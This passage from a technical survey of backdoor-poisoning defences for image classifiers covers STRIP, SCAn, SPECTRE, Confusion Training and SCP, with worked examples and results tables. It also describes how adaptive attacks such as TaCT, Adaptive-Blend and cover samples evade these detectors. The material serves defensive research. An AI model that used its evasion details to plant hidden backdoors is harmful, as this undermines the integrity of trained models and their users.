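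where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an FRR of 1%, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The defender needs no triggered images to calculate it.

The normal distribution is only an approximation. In one of the digit experiments, an FRR of 0.05% gave a negative threshold, which no image's score could fall below. A follow-up paper, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), sets the threshold by sorting the clean scores instead. With 2,000 clean images and an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score.

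Other implementations use different rules, such as BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip*, which flags any image whose score falls outside the range of scores of the defender's clean images. With 2,500 clean images, another clean image from the same source would have only a 2 in 2,501 chance of being flagged. Two papers can therefore report results for "STRIP" with very different false positive rates.

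### A worked example

Suppose a network has three classes and a backdoor whose target class is "bird". The defender tests a picture of a truck, with and without the trigger, by blending it with pictures of a cat, a bird and another truck. The probabilities below are invented.

| Tested image | Blended with | Bird | Cat | Truck | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | Cat | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.23 |
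| Clean truck | Bird | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Clean truck | Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Triggered truck | Cat | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Triggered truck | Bird | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| Triggered truck | Truck | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The clean truck scores 1.03 on average and the triggered truck 0.19. If clean images had a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, an FRR of 1% would put the threshold at 0.30, so the defender would flag only the triggered truck.

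STRIP's formula doesn't quite match the idea that predictions for a clean image change from copy to copy, because the score measures how uncertain the network is about each copy separately. If the network assigned the three copies to cat, bird and truck with complete confidence, the score would be zero, the same as for a perfect trigger. Taking the entropy of the average prediction would avoid this problem and give 1.58 bits. Li and colleagues describe STRIP this way in their ISSBA paper, although it isn't the original formula.

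The original score works because a network's prediction for a blend of two unrelated pictures usually has high entropy. The entropy is lower for digits, where clean images averaged only about 0.2 bits even though the predicted digit often changed.

### The original experiments

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German road signs in 43 classes). For each combination of dataset and trigger, they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with $N=100$ blended copies of each. The attacks succeeded on at least 99.8% of triggered images.

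| Dataset | Trigger | Mean clean score | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 1.1% | 1.85% | not reported |
| MNIST | Heart the size of the image | 0.189 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

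The abstract gives an overall FAR of less than 1% at an FRR of 1%. That holds on average, but STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with the square, the simplest trigger. On CIFAR-10, clean and triggered scores did not overlap. With the small pattern, the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest triggered score was below 0.00000001.

Gao and colleagues also varied the triggers on CIFAR-10. When they made the small pattern 90% transparent, the FAR was 0.1% at an FRR of 0.5%. Ten different triggers for one target class caused no errors, and ten triggers for ten different classes gave a FAR of at most 0.1%. Images overlaid entirely with a 70% transparent picture of Hello Kitty were also fully separable from clean ones, but only narrowly. The highest triggered score was 0.0024, and the lowest clean score was 0.0035.

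Screening takes longer with more copies. On GTSRB, ten copies were enough to separate the groups, and screening added about 6 milliseconds per image to the 4.6 the network took for its ordinary prediction. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing $N$ until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops changing much.

The images used for blending need not resemble the training data. In the follow-up, Gao and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 images with road signs, and road signs with CIFAR-10 images, and still had no errors. They also adapted the method to text by replacing 70% of the words in each copy, but this worked less well with few classes. Film reviews are either positive or negative, so about half of the replacement words came from reviews of the class the network had already predicted, and these hardly changed its prediction. At an FRR of 3%, the FAR was 10.3%. It fell to 2.05% when they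 took the words only from reviews of the opposite class.

### Filtering a training set

The original paper rules out using STRIP to screen training data, the use that matters most here. Gao and colleagues assume that an outside party trains the model and is unlikely to hand over the poisoned training data. They argue that this makes Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering ineffective in their setting. Later researchers nevertheless applied STRIP to training sets, using some clean images to score every training image. For CIFAR-10 with 100 copies per image, this requires five million predictions, but the results are no longer needed immediately.

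One difference is that the network has already fitted the images under test. *The Victim and The Beneficiary (2024)*, which filters samples by the entropy of their ordinary, unblended predictions, shows why this is a problem. After one pass over the training data, poisons tend to have much lower entropy than clean samples. With further training, the entropy of clean samples also falls, so the filter flags more and more of them.

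Blending should reduce this problem, because the network was not trained on the blended copies. Still, a training image may affect the prediction for a blend more than a new image would. Clean training images would then have lower entropy than the held-out images used to set the threshold, and the true FPR would exceed the chosen FRR.

Published results suggest that this effect is small. In the PSBD experiments, Li and colleagues used STRIP to filter three training sets under seven attacks each, and its FPR was always between 7% and 12%. In *VDC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) obtained FPRs of 9% to 13% in 12 other tests. Both ranges are what one would expect from an FRR set at about 10%.

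The defender therefore largely sets STRIP's FPR, which makes it a poor measure of how well the method separates clean samples from poisons. At an FRR of 10%, a defender loses about a tenth of the clean images whether STRIP finds every poison or none. An FRR of 1%, as in the original experiments, would reduce the loss to about a hundredth, but more poisons might remain. The discarded clean images are the ones that the network still recognises confidently when blended with another picture, so they may include some of the clearest examples of their class.

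In several experiments, Gao and colleagues found that many of the triggered inputs that STRIP missed no longer activated the backdoor. When they excluded such inputs from a test on spoken digits, the FAR fell from 5.3% to 3.55% at an FRR of 3%. An input like this is harmless at run time, but in a training set it still combines the trigger with the target label, so it can help to plant the backdoor again when the defender retrains.

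STRIP does not need poisoned images to be a minority of their class, because it compares each image's prediction entropy with a fixed threshold.

### Attacks that should defeat it

STRIP depends on a trigger that survives blending, works on any source image and always leads to the same class. An attacker can try to violate each of these conditions.

Blending can damage or obscure a trigger. *MISA (2021)*, a rival run-time defence, gives examples of blended images in which the network no longer responds to the trigger. The scores of clean and triggered images overlapped so much for road signs and pictures of clothing that a suitable threshold might not exist. Images with triggers in the main part of the picture, where blending is most likely to interfere, could score higher than clean images.

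Faint triggers should also be vulnerable, although the evidence is inconsistent. The Blend attack overlays a faint picture on the whole image. When used to filter CIFAR-10, STRIP found 99% of Blend poisons in Li and colleagues' test but only 33% in Zhu and colleagues'. On larger images, it found 25% in Li and colleagues' test and 99% in Zhu and colleagues'. The outcome evidently depends on details such as how strong the overlay is and how thoroughly the network has learned it.

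ISSBA should be harder still for STRIP to detect, because its noise is made for a specific image, which blending changes. Li and colleagues found that ISSBA images had significantly higher entropy than those of earlier attacks, though STRIP still detected most of the ISSBA poisons in later tests. Label-Consistent should do little to evade STRIP, because STRIP ignores the labels of the training images and a clean-label attack's trigger still has to work on images from every class.

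Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is ineffective against a trigger that works only on certain source classes. They built such a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with "horse" as the target. The trigger worked on 98% of images from seven source classes, but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. The attack requires cover samples from the other classes. The scores of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender would need some triggered images to use the difference. Gao and colleagues consider this attack outside their threat model, and add that an attacker interested only in particular inputs could more easily use adversarial examples, which require no poisoning.

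Cover samples were a more general weakness for STRIP. Li and colleagues tested WaNet, which warps an image slightly instead of adding a pattern, with two cover samples per poison, and Adaptive-Blend, a version of Blend designed to evade detectors, with one. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught 5% of the WaNet poisons while flagging 10% of the clean images, and 1.4% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons while flagging 7% of the clean images. Flagging the same number of images at random would have caught more poisons. Cover samples teach the network that the trigger alone does not determine the label, so blending probably leaves it at least as uncertain about poisons as about clean images. Zhu and colleagues also found that STRIP caught only 3% to 4% of WaNet poisons, so the failure was not limited to one implementation.

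An attacker could also avoid using a single target class. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) describes a backdoor that causes scattered wrong predictions, intended for dataset owners who want to prove that someone trained on their data. Its triggered images had more than 100 times the entropy of BadNets images. Such a backdoor would be of little use to an attacker who wants a specific wrong prediction, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

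A simpler option is to weaken the attack. Gao and colleagues tested a public road-sign model with a backdoor that worked on 97.4% of triggered images. At an FRR of 3%, STRIP missed 7.3% of the triggered images, compared with none in their own experiments on road signs. They argue that stronger attacks are easier to detect, so an attacker must accept a lower success rate to escape STRIP. In this case, however, the reduction was under three percentage points.

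Gao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against STRIP. They blended each of 600 poisoned images with ten clean ones, one at a time, gave the 6,000 blends random labels and added them to the training set. The network learned to make uncertain predictions on blended images, so clean and triggered images received similar entropy scores. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. Gao and colleagues point out that the defender would notice something wrong, because every clean image now scored above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, and the scores no longer followed a normal distribution. That is enough for a defender who only needs to know whether to trust the model, but someone filtering a training set would learn that it contains poisons without learning which images they are. The blended images might be easy to spot by other means, and it is unclear whether a smaller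 number would hide the poisons without raising the clean scores so noticeably.

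## 2019–2023: Poisons that resemble their class, and stronger latent statistics

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering can work only if a class's poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in the latent representation, an assumption called latent separability. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) showed that an attacker who controls the network's training can break this assumption by making the two groups so similar that the backdoor evades both detectors. An attacker who can only alter training images has much less control, so it remained unclear whether poisoned data alone could have the same effect.

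### Source-specific triggers, cover samples and WaNet

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, first examined why ordinary poisons stand out. They took 200 road signs from a single class, about 0.5% of the training set, added a trigger and relabelled them as the target class. Although the trigger appeared on only one class of sign in training, the network assigned 55% of triggered signs from all classes to the target class, along with 99% of random triggered pictures that showed no road sign. The trigger alone largely determined the latent vector, which put poisons far from the clean samples of the target class.

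Their attack, TaCT, removes this dominance with a source-specific trigger, which works only on images from classes the attacker has chosen. The attacker poisons images from those classes and adds cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. To fit both sets, the network has to combine the trigger with the content of the image, so the poisons' latent vectors depend more on ordinary features. A few cover samples are enough. With 2% of the training set poisoned and 0.1% used as cover samples, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12% of images from other classes. With 1% used as cover samples, the rate for other classes fell to 5%.

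STRIP did badly against TaCT. At a TPR of 95%, its FPR was 75% on road signs and 22% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2% and zero under an ordinary attack. Under TaCT, the trigger depends on source-class features, which STRIP damages when it blends a triggered image with another picture. Activation Clustering's FPR at the same TPR rose from zero to 78% on road signs and 21% on CIFAR-10. These Activation Clustering rates are for whole classes, because Tang and colleagues tested whether the method could tell a poisoned class from a clean one.

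STRIP also finds few WaNet poisons, and their slight warp is hard to see, but their latent vectors can still reveal them. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, plotted the latent vectors of CIFAR-10's target class at a global poisoning rate of 2% and found that the WaNet poisons formed a visibly separate group. The network probably learns the warp as one strong rule, much as it would learn a patch.

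### SCAn: one group or two

Tang and colleagues developed SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), presented at a conference in 2021, to counter their own attack. SCAn uses the other classes to estimate how much samples of one class normally differ from each other, whereas earlier latent detectors examined each class in isolation.

It treats each latent vector as the sum of two parts,

$$r = \mu_t + e$$

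where $\mu_t$ is the same for all samples of class $t$ and $e$ is the variation of the individual sample. For a road sign, $\mu_t$ would represent the type of sign, and $e$ the lighting, angle and distance. SCAn assumes that $e$ has the same distribution in every class. A clean class then has one centre, and a poisoned class has two, with the same spread around each.

The defender needs some trusted clean images and proceeds as follows.

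1. Estimate the covariance $S_e$ of the variation from the clean images. The class part and the variation are not directly observable, so an expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating the two parts and estimating their covariances.
2. Describe each class in the training set with a single centre $\mu_t$.
3. Describe the same class with two centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Start from a random split, estimate both centres, reassign each sample to the nearer one, and repeat until the split stops changing. The squared distance is
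$$d^2(r,\mu) = (r-\mu)^\top S_e^{-1}(r-\mu)$$
which discounts differences in directions where samples naturally vary a lot.
4. Measure how much better two centres fit the class than one,
$$J_t = \sum_{r}\big[d^2(r,\mu_t) - d^2(r,\mu_{j(r)})\big]$$
where $j(r)$ is the group to which sample $r$ belongs.
5. Compare $J_t$ with the values for the other classes.

$J_t$ is a likelihood-ratio statistic, equal to twice the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the data under two groups and under one. Two centres almost always fit better than one, even for a clean class, so SCAn's last step compares $J_t$ with the values for all classes. It subtracts their median and divides by 1.4826 times their median absolute deviation, an estimate of spread that a few extreme classes can't distort. SCAn counts a class as poisoned if the result is above $e^2 \approx 7.39$, where $e$ is here the base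 of the natural logarithm.

If the split is correct, the statistic has a simple form. For a class of $n$ samples with an in-class poisoning rate of $\varepsilon$ and a gap $\Delta$ between the two centres,

$$J_t = n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^\top S_e^{-1}\Delta$$

This expression has the same value at a poisoning rate of 20% as at 80%, so, unlike with Spectral Signatures, a poisoned majority does not reverse SCAn's result. But it does not identify which group contains the poisons. In the version that screens new images, Tang and colleagues treat the group with fewer of the clean images as poisoned. Very small attacks are hard to detect because $J_t$ has to exceed the normal differences between classes, and when $\varepsilon$ is small, $J_t$ is roughly the number of poisons times the squared gap. Tang and colleagues estimated that the screening version needs about 50 triggered images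 to be reliable.

In the main experiments, they poisoned 2% of the training set, added 1% cover samples, and used clean images equal to 10% of the dataset. They tested four triggers on road signs, ImageNet (a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes) and faces. The target class scored orders of magnitude above the clean classes. In the comparison with Activation Clustering, SCAn's FPR for classes under TaCT, at a TPR of 95%, was 0.15% on road signs and zero on CIFAR-10. For individual images, it was 0.3% and 0.5%.

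A much smaller clean set, equal to 0.3% of the dataset, was enough in one test. In another, SCAn still worked when 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss target classes when an attacker planted eight or more backdoors at once, each with a different trigger and target.

The assumption of shared variation is natural for faces and road signs, which are photographed under similar conditions. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, because how frogs vary has little to do with how trucks vary. SCAn still worked on CIFAR-10 in Tang and colleagues' tests, which used 1,000 poisoned images.

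### SPECTRE: whitening before scoring

Spectral Signatures relies on the direction of greatest variance, which may reflect natural variation among the clean samples rather than the trigger. SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, also removes the samples with the highest outlier scores, but it rescales the latent vectors first and calculates the scores differently.

Suppose a class contains eight clean samples, two at each of the points $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. The horizontal coordinate might represent the size of the bird in each picture, which varies a lot. An attacker adds two poisons at $(0,6)$. The mean of the ten samples is $(0,1.2)$, and the squared deviations add up to 800 horizontally and 65.6 vertically. Spectral Signatures therefore scores each sample by its squared horizontal distance from the mean. Each clean sample scores 100 and each poison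 scores zero, so the method discards clean samples and keeps both poisons.

Whitening rescales the data so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Here, the clean samples have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically, so whitening divides the horizontal coordinate by 10 and leaves the vertical one unchanged. The clean samples move to $(\pm1,\pm1)$, while the poisons stay at $(0,6)$ and are now obvious.

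But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. Whitening with the mean and variance of all ten samples would undo much of the benefit, because the poisons increase the variance in their own direction. Every direction would then have a variance of 1, and none would stand out.

| Method | Score of clean samples | Score of each poison |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 100 | 0 |
| Squared length after whitening with all samples | 1.3 or 2.0 | 3.5 |
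| SPECTRE's score after whitening with clean statistics | 1 | 35 |

SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which limits how far a minority of arbitrary samples can shift the estimated mean and covariance. For each class, it takes these steps:

1. Project the latent vectors onto their top $k$ singular directions.
2. Estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean samples robustly.
3. Whiten every projected vector, $z_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(r_i-\hat\mu)$.
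4. Calculate an outlier score for each $z_i$.
5. Remove $1.5$ times the assumed number of poisons, starting with the highest scores.

The first step is necessary because robust estimation requires a lot of data. The theoretical guarantee assumes that clean samples are normally distributed, and the number of samples it requires grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. For the 4,096-entry latent vectors that Hayase and colleagues used, this expression gives nearly seven billion at a poisoning rate of 5%, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class. Even with 50 dimensions it gives a million, so the guarantee explains the design but does not cover the experiments.

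For the score, Hayase and colleagues adapted a measure called quantum entropy (QUE) scoring. Let $C = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$, which describes the spread of the whitened data. Then

$$\tau_i = \frac{z_i^\top Q z_i}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(C-I)}{\|C\|-1}\right)$$

With $\alpha=0$, every direction counts equally and the score is proportional to the squared length of $z_i$. As $\alpha$ increases, the directions with the most remaining variance get more weight, until only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha=4$, which gives the vertical direction in the example above 98% of the weight. An intermediate $\alpha$ is useful because poisons can differ from clean samples in one direction or several. With 250 poisons divided between two trigger pixels, the squared length left 69 poisons in the training set, the top direction left 97, and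 $\alpha=4$ left 30.

No single value of $k$ worked in every experiment. With 20 dimensions, the method missed every poison in at least one case, and with 100 it found only 4% of them in the worst case. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each one, it removes the suspected samples, estimates the covariance of the rest, and whitens the whole class again. If the removed samples were poisons, they now lie far out and raise their average QUE score. SPECTRE keeps the $k$ that gives the highest average score, and this choice found 98% of the poisons on average. It also picks the class with the highest average score as the target class, which was correct in every experiment where the attack success rate exceeded 33%.

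The next table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10. The poisons were trucks relabelled as deer, with either single coloured pixels or periodic stripes as triggers. In the third row, three groups of poisons had different trigger pixels.

| Trigger | Poisons (global rate) | Attack success, no defence | After Spectral Signatures | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 (0.5%) | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
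| One pixel | 125 (0.25%) | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 (1%) | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 500 (1%) | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

In the second row, Spectral Signatures made matters worse because it removed clean deer images and left the poisons. The first row contrasts with Tran and colleagues' original results, where the method removed at least three quarters of 250 single-pixel poisons in every main run. The method's performance at this poisoning rate evidently depends on factors such as the trigger and the classes.

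SPECTRE also found every poison in nine tests of Label-Consistent with 62 to 250 poisons, or about 0.12% to 0.5% of the training set. Spectral Signatures found every poison in two of the three tests with 250, but never more than 28 in the six smaller tests. Hayase and colleagues tested which parts of SPECTRE caused the improvement. With 125 poisons divided among three pixels, scoring without whitening found none, ordinary whitening found 37, and robust whitening found 123.

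These poisons were at most a tenth of their class. If they were the majority, a robust estimator would fit the poisons and treat the clean samples as outliers. The defender still has to supply the number of poisons, and the removal budget calculated from it largely determined SPECTRE's scores in a 2025 comparison.

### Attacks that reduce the separation

By 2021, the reported results for SCAn and SPECTRE against known attacks were nearly perfect. Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks to weaken latent separability by altering only the training data. Adaptive-Blend is a modified version of Blend, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches.

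Both attacks use cover samples, with source images from all classes. The trigger therefore appears with the target label on some images and with the correct label on others, and the network has to use the rest of the image to tell them apart. This alone would also weaken the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues compensated by using fainter or partial triggers in the training data than at test time. They also varied the trigger between poisons so that the poisons would not form a single cluster.

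They poisoned 150 images in CIFAR-10, a global rate of 0.3% and an in-class rate of about 3%. Adaptive-Blend used another 150 images as cover samples, and Adaptive-Patch used 300. The table shows each detector's TPR, averaged over three runs with ResNet-20, a small network.

| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
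| Label-Consistent | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| TaCT | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After filtering and retraining, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded on at least 62% of triggered images, compared with 76.5% before filtering. Adaptive-Patch still succeeded on at least 93%. When samples were grouped by whether they were actually poisoned, the silhouette score was about 0.1 for both attacks and above 0.25 for all the others.

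The detectors also differ greatly on the older attacks at a low poisoning rate. SPECTRE found almost all the poisons in each attack, while Activation Clustering was reliable only against BadNets. Averages such as 33.3% and 66.7% probably mean that a detector found all the poisons in one or two runs and none in the rest.

Hiding the poisons made the attack less effective. Without cover samples, Adaptive-Blend succeeded on 89% of triggered images, but SPECTRE found 67% of its poisons. With 450 cover samples, SPECTRE found none, but the attack success rate fell to 56.5%. The attacks also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisons to 1,000. They conclude that the network learns a strong signal for the trigger when enough images contain it, regardless of the cover samples.

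A linear classifier could still partly separate poisons from clean samples when Qi and colleagues gave it information the detectors lacked, namely which samples were poisoned. Results also varied with the network and the data. With VGG-16, a larger network, Spectral Signatures found more than half of the poisons from both attacks. On road signs, it found 43% of the poisons for Adaptive-Blend and 74% for Adaptive-Patch, but it also discarded about a fifth of the clean images.

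Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, later measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the images, the latent representation and the network's parameters, using four image datasets and three network architectures. WaNet changed the images very little but often left traces inside the network. The two adaptive attacks produced little latent separation but had more noticeable triggers, especially at test time. No group of attacks left consistently small traces in all three places, so an invisible trigger is weak evidence that a latent detector will fail.

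Tajalli and colleagues also found that low latent separation can simply mean that the attack failed. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Adaptive-Patch succeeded on 92% of triggered images in CIFAR-10 but at most 3% in each of the other three datasets. Poisons that the network never learned to associate with the target class would be unlikely to stand out. Adaptive-Blend succeeded more consistently, at rates between 54% and 88%. Two common measures of latent separation often ranked the attacks differently.

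### Confusion Training

A defender who trains a network normally and then looks for signs of poisoning depends on whatever traces the attacker has left. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that the defender should instead use the control over training that they have once the attacker has handed over the data. They can choose a training procedure that makes poisons easier to detect, even if the resulting network is useless as a classifier.

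Their method, Confusion Training, makes the network forget how to recognise ordinary images while it keeps the backdoor. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data in the usual way, then continues with two batches of images at each step. One batch comes from the suspect set with its given labels. The other comes from a small set of trusted clean images, to which the defender assigns random wrong labels. The loss is

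$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda-1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ above 2, so that the wrongly labelled batch has more influence.

The wrong labels destroy the connection between the shape of a bird and the label "bird", but they don't affect the connection between the trigger and the target class, because no trusted image contains the trigger. By the end of training, the network misclassifies most clean training images but still gives the poisons their assigned label, so the defender flags the samples whose labels the network still predicts.

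The random labels change at every step, since the network could otherwise memorise them and then fit everything again. They also exclude each image's correct class, which pushes accuracy on clean images below chance and so reduces false positives. The trusted images don't need labels, because the first-stage network can supply them. Qi and colleagues used between 250 and 2,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10. They repeat the procedure several times, each time discarding the suspect samples with the highest loss, so poisons make up a growing share of those that remain. Like SCAn, the final version looks for poisons only in classes that seem to contain two groups.

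They compared the method with earlier detectors on ResNet-18 and tried to use the minimum poisoning rate for each attack. The table gives the TPR, with the FPR in brackets.

| Attack and dataset | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 87% (48%) | 88% (0%) | 89% (23%) | 97% (0.3%) |
| WaNet, road signs | 54% (50%) | 93% (2%) | 0% (10%) | 99.6% (0.6%) |
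| TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 25% (4%) | 0% (2%) | 100% (2%) | 100% (2%) |
| TaCT, road signs | 99% (25%) | 100% (3%) | 0% (6%) | 99% (2%) |
| Adaptive-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 52% (4%) | 0% (2%) | 90% (2%) | 96% (4%) |
| Adaptive-Blend, road signs | 43% (18%) | 0% (1%) | 0% (4%) | 98% (2%) |

Across 20 combinations of attack and dataset, Confusion Training found at least 94% of the poisons with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. On data without any poisons, it discarded 2% to 3% of the images.

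The SPECTRE column shows that the method found 90% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons in CIFAR-10 on ResNet-18, compared with 7% in the earlier test on ResNet-20. According to Qi and colleagues, the standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, while their ResNet-20 has only 270,000, and the larger network separates poisoned and clean samples more strongly. Poisons that are hard to detect in one network may therefore be easier to detect in another, and the defender chooses which network to use. SPECTRE still had trouble with road signs, even on the larger network. SCAn failed against TaCT on CIFAR-10, even though Tang and colleagues had designed it for that attack and reported an FPR of at most 0.5% on that dataset at a TPR of 95%.

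Qi and colleagues also argue formally that the best possible training procedure gives a detector at least as good as ordinary training does. This is true because ordinary training is one of the options, but the argument doesn't help a defender find a better procedure or show that Confusion Training is one. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Confusion Training found 95% of WaNet poisons on CIFAR-10 and none on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

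### Backdoors and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding poisoned samples is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and ordinary images contain many such features.

Suppose 5% of the bird pictures in a dataset have a small mark in the corner and no other pictures do. An attacker may have added the mark to plant a clean-label backdoor, or the marked pictures may come from a wildlife photographer who signs every photograph. The images and labels could be identical in both cases, and a network trained on them would learn the same rule. A detector that uses only the dataset must flag the same pictures in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

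Wrong labels, such as "bird" on an image of a truck, seem to make a dirty-label attack easier to recognise, but only with outside knowledge of what birds look like. Honest datasets also contain mislabelled images.

Existing defences therefore rely on different assumptions. Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE assume latent separability. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small change to the image. Other methods make assumptions about how the backdoor affects the model's predictions, so the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or where the poisoned samples' latent vectors lie. Certified defences assume a limit on how much of the data the attacker can change, and guarantee protection only within that limit.

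Trusted clean images can supply some of the missing information. If they include signed photographs from several classes, Confusion Training would weaken the connection between the signature and the label "bird", and would probably not flag the photographer's pictures as poisons. It probably would flag them if none of the trusted images had a signature.

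## 2023–2024: SCP and the consistency of predictions on brightened images

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the detector SCALE-UP, which Li and colleagues call SCP in their PSBD paper. Like STRIP, it was designed to screen images sent to a deployed model. SCP brightens the image and needs only the predicted label, not the class probabilities that STRIP uses, so a customer of an online image-recognition service could use it without access to the model.

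SCP builds on earlier work in which backdoors kept working, or worked better, when the trigger's pixels had higher values. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can't brighten it alone, so SCP brightens the whole image. Guo and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets and ISSBA attacks, comparing networks with and without backdoors. Confidence in the original prediction fell in every case except for triggered images in a backdoored network, where it stayed fairly stable.

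### The score and a worked example

Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The defender multiplies every value by a factor $n$ and sets any result above 1 back to 1, which is known as clipping. If $C(x)$ is the label the network predicts for image $x$ and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of factors, the scaled prediction consistency is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

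$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x) = C(x)\}$$

The defender flags $x$ if the score is above a threshold $T$. Guo and colleagues suggest the factors 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 but let the defender choose $T$. With five factors, the score can take only six values, so a small change in $T$ may have no effect or a large one.

Multiplying by 3 turns every pixel value above a third into 1, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 0.09. Most photographs are then largely white, with only their darkest parts still visible.

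The predictions below are invented. They are for four pictures of trucks and a backdoor whose target class is "bird".

| Factor | Clean truck | Truck with trigger | Dark clean truck | Truck with faint trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | Truck | Bird | Truck | Bird |
| 3 | Truck | Bird | Truck | Bird |
| 5 | Car | Bird | Truck | Bird |
| 7 | Ship | Bird | Truck | Plane |
| 9 | Plane | Bird | Truck | Plane |
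| 11 | Plane | Bird | Car | Plane |
| Score | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the defender gets the first two pictures right, wrongly flags the dark truck and misses the faint trigger.

Clean images of some classes keep their predicted labels when brightened more often than those of other classes. A second version of SCP corrects for this by using about 100 clean images per class to compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each class's scores. It then adjusts each image's score according to its predicted class. The published formula rescales the score and $\mu/\sigma$ to a similar size and subtracts the second from the first, whereas ordinary standardisation would use $(\text{SPC}-\mu)/\sigma$. The correction made little difference, raising the average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.933.

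### The theoretical argument

Guo and colleagues explain the stability of triggered images with a simplified model, kernel regression, in which every training image votes for its own label. The weight of a vote falls with the distance between the training image $x_i$ and the image under test $x$:

$$K(x, x_i) = e^{-2\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

The proof takes a triggered image, multiplies it by $n$, and compares its distance from a poison with its distance from the same training image without the trigger. For a patch, the two distances differ only at the trigger's pixels. If a trigger pixel has value $t$ and the clean image has $x_i$ there, the squared distance to the clean image exceeds the squared distance to the poison by

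$$(t-x_i)^2 + 2(n-1)\,t\,(t-x_i)$$

summed over those pixels. The first term is never negative, and the proof assumes that the second averages out to about zero. The brightened image is then closer to the poisons. If the training set contains as many poisons as clean images, the target class receives at least half of the votes, so the prediction stays the same.

The assumption about the second term is reasonable only for some triggers. For a white trigger, $t=1$ and the term is positive or zero, which supports the argument. For a dark grey pixel with $t=0.3$ on a light background of 0.8, a factor of 11 gives $0.25 - 3 = -2.75$, and the brightened image is closer to the clean image.

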